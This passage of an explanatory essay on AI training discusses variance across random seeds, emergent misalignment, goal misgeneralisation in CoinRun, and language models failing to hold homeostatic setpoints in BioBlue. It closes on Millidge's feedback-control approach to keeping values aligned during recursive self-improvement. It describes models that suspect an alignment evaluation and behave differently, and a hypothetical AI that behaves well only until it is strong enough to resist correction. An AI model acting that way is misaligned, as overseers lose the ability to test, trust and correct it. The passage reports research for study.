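All six runs started from the same trained model, so random starting weights can't explain the spread. Most of the spread remained after switching off dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training. Ginjala and colleagues suspect the order of the training examples, though small differences in the hardware's arithmetic may also have contributed. Going through the same speech three times didn't reduce the spread. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech reduced it but didn't remove it, perhaps because the added recordings penalised some habits that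 the first set didn't.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that retraining a model with another seed could move its score on a 1,000-question test by about twice the usual margin of error, which was 3.4 points either way. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that human-like errors of judgement varied somewhat more than general knowledge did across models trained with three different seeds.

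Larger models may vary less between training runs in some respects. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared how models trained from different seeds predict the next word. During training, the predictions first became more alike, then moved apart, and then slowly converged again, except in the smaller models. Larger models converged again faster. Common words and grammatical words converged more reliably than rare words and those that carry most of the meaning. This favours consistency in everyday language, but rare words are closer to the unfamiliar cases that cause trouble.

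Some unscored behaviour varies less than these results might suggest. Training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, sometimes makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found this consistently across seeds in only 2 of 12 open models, and larger models were more susceptible. The bad behaviour appeared after the model had nearly mastered the narrow task. Stopping training early prevented it and kept 93% of the task performance on average.

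*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) describes varying the training schedule for one narrow task in search of a model that did the task equally well but behaved better in general. The researchers found no strong example. This is consistent with the success of early stopping, because early stopping gives up a little task performance. In this case the narrow training signal seems to have determined the model's general behaviour too, and for the worse, so training with more seeds would probably not have helped.

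### The right reward and the wrong goal

An agent can also learn a skill well but use it for the wrong purpose. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) defines goal misgeneralisation as achieving the intended goal in training but pursuing a different one afterwards.

The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts that researchers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agents learned to go right instead of to seek the coin. When the coin is somewhere else, they still handle the obstacles skilfully but head for the right-hand end.

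The reward was correct, since the agents received it only for getting the coin. But "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward on every training level, so more training on those levels couldn't have favoured one over the other. Placing the coin at random would separate these two goals but not others, such as "get the coin" and "get the round yellow thing", and a designer can only separate goals she has thought of.

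Language models face the same ambiguity when the people or programs that score them can't tell a correct answer from a convincing one, since both earn the same reward. One possible remedy, discussed in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, is to score each step of the model's reasoning as well as the final answer. This catches more errors in mathematics, where a grader can check each step on its own. The paper notes that nobody has shown that it would reveal an agent pursuing the wrong goal over a long task. There is good reason to doubt that it would, since each step of the CoinRun agent's route was competent even though the agent was pursuing the wrong goal.

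### Setpoints as the learner's own goal

A designer who can't be sure which goal a learner will pick up might at least prefer one with a natural limit. A goal such as "as much food as possible" always rewards getting more. A homeostatic goal, such as "keep blood sugar near this level", rewards the learner less the further it goes past the setpoint, so excess is as bad as shortage. With a homeostatic goal, the learner itself has to act as the controller.

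*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models could follow a setpoint. It ran each of two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, for ten trials of 100 steps on every task. At each step the model read the current levels and its latest rewards as text, and replied with the amounts it would consume. The test didn't retrain the models, so it shows how well they follow a setpoint described to them.

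With a single quantity to keep near its target while it fluctuated at random, both models largely succeeded. With two independent quantities, A and B, both often failed. In one trial, GPT-4o mini kept A near its target and did this with B:

| Step | Amount of B consumed | Random change in B | B's excess over its target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0 | 0 | 287 |
| 29 | 10 | +1 | 298 |
| 30 | 0 | +3 | 301 |
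| 31 | 15 | −7 | 309 |
| 32 | 20 | −2 | 327 |
| 33 | 25 | +2 | 354 |
| 98 | 320 | −5 | 10,657 |
| 99 | 325 | +2 | 10,984 |

Consuming none of B would have been better at each of these steps. The model kept adding five to its previous amount, with a few interruptions, while its input showed the excess growing. In another trial, the same model kept both quantities close to their targets until about step 41. It then began consuming too much of B, which ended 227 above its target.

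The timing of the failures suggests that the models understood the task. They often failed after a period of success, with plenty of room left in the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several untested causes. A model may start to continue the pattern of its own recent answers, which would explain the steady increases of five. Or it may fall back on maximising a single goal, perhaps because of how companies combine different goals in training. If a model can divide 10 units between two goals and its reward is the simple sum, giving everything to one goal is as good as an even split. If the reward for each goal is the square root of the amount, an even split earns about 4.5 in total, while giving everything to one goal earns about 3.2.

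However, the models failed even though the rewards in the test favoured balance. In another task, the model had to divide up to 10 units at each step between two goals with diminishing returns. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave everything to one goal from step 11 onward. Telling the models to balance the two goals helped a good deal, but in one trial GPT-4o mini began with an even split and was giving everything to one goal by step 6.

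Pihlakas and Kuriakose wanted to illustrate kinds of failure, and they don't report how often each occurred. Some trials went well to the end, and much stronger models have since replaced the two they tested. But newer agents can also go wrong after a good start. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes tests in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop of bad decisions and rarely recovered. These failures weren't clearly related to how full the context window was. In one *ReLiveGym* (2026) task, agents had to send a news digest every day. One run of Claude Haiku went normally for a week, and then the agent slept for three weeks. On another task, agents often chose at the start how long to wait between checks and then hardly changed it, which is close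 to open-loop control.

Ordinary code would do much better on the two-quantity task by consuming exactly the shortfall when a quantity was below its target and nothing when it was above. The same rule could supervise a language model by refusing any amount larger than the shortfall, which would have stopped the runaway immediately. So when a sensor can measure a quantity, there is little reason to rely on the learner to keep it at its target. Homeostatic goals would be more useful for things that no simple rule can measure, but they are also much harder to test in those cases.

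### Correcting an AI's values while it improves itself

A training signal can continue after an AI goes into use. In *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem*, Beren Millidge, a researcher in AI and neuroscience, considers recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI repeatedly makes itself more capable. Many people who worry about RSI assume that developers must give the AI exactly the right values beforehand and hope those values survive. Millidge compares this to aiming a rocket at Mars so precisely that it needs no steering, which nobody could do because small errors at launch become enormous on the way. Real spacecraft get there by measuring and correcting their course.

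He proposes to treat an AI's values in the same way, and lists what a controller would need:

- sensors, meaning tests that detect as many kinds of change in the AI's values as possible, including methods that look inside the network
- actuators that can move the values back, such as further training or direct changes to the network's internal activity
- a target and a way to calculate the distance from it, along with actuators that reliably push in the expected direction
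- a short delay between a change and its correction, if necessary by pausing the AI after each round of improvement.

Suppose each round of self-improvement multiplies the AI's distance from its target by 1.5, and developers then measure the distance and remove 60% of it. Each round leaves 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 times the previous distance, so after ten rounds less than 1% of the original distance is left. Without correction, the distance would have grown 58-fold. If a controller could do this, developers wouldn't need perfect values at the start or a full theory of how self-improvement works. Millidge thinks some current models, such as Claude, may already be close enough to a good target to start from.

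The replies to his essay mostly accept the need for feedback but question whether anyone can supply the parts. One commenter objected that the target is vague and that there is no reliable way to measure how close a model is to it. With such a measure, developers could train the model towards the target and would hardly need control theory. The commenter added that a controller is only as good as its feedback, and that optimising for an imperfect measure tends to make that measure less accurate.

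Suppose that the tests in the example always miss the same amount of the deviation, *b*, and developers remove 60% of the rest. The distance after each round is then 0.6 times the previous distance plus 0.6*b*, so it settles at 1.5*b*. Repeated corrections never remove this remaining distance, and it is larger than *b* because the deviation grows between corrections. If no test detects a particular kind of change, that part of the deviation still grows 58-fold in ten rounds, however well the controller handles the rest.

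A model may behave differently when it suspects a test, so tests of its values have a weakness that thermometers don't. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Millidge's best answer is that developers can inspect all of an AI's weights and internal activity, so in principle nothing is hidden. He concedes that turning this access into a usable sensor will probably take significant advances in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks.

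Another commenter thought Millidge had misread the pessimists as expecting small errors in an AI's values to grow. Many of them instead expect the first such AI to have the wrong goals already and to behave well only because it is still too weak to gain anything by resisting. In that case the tests would show no deviation, and the controller would have nothing to correct until the AI was strong enough to resist. Pausing between rounds would give the developers more time for testing, but it would help only if a test could distinguish good values from good behaviour.
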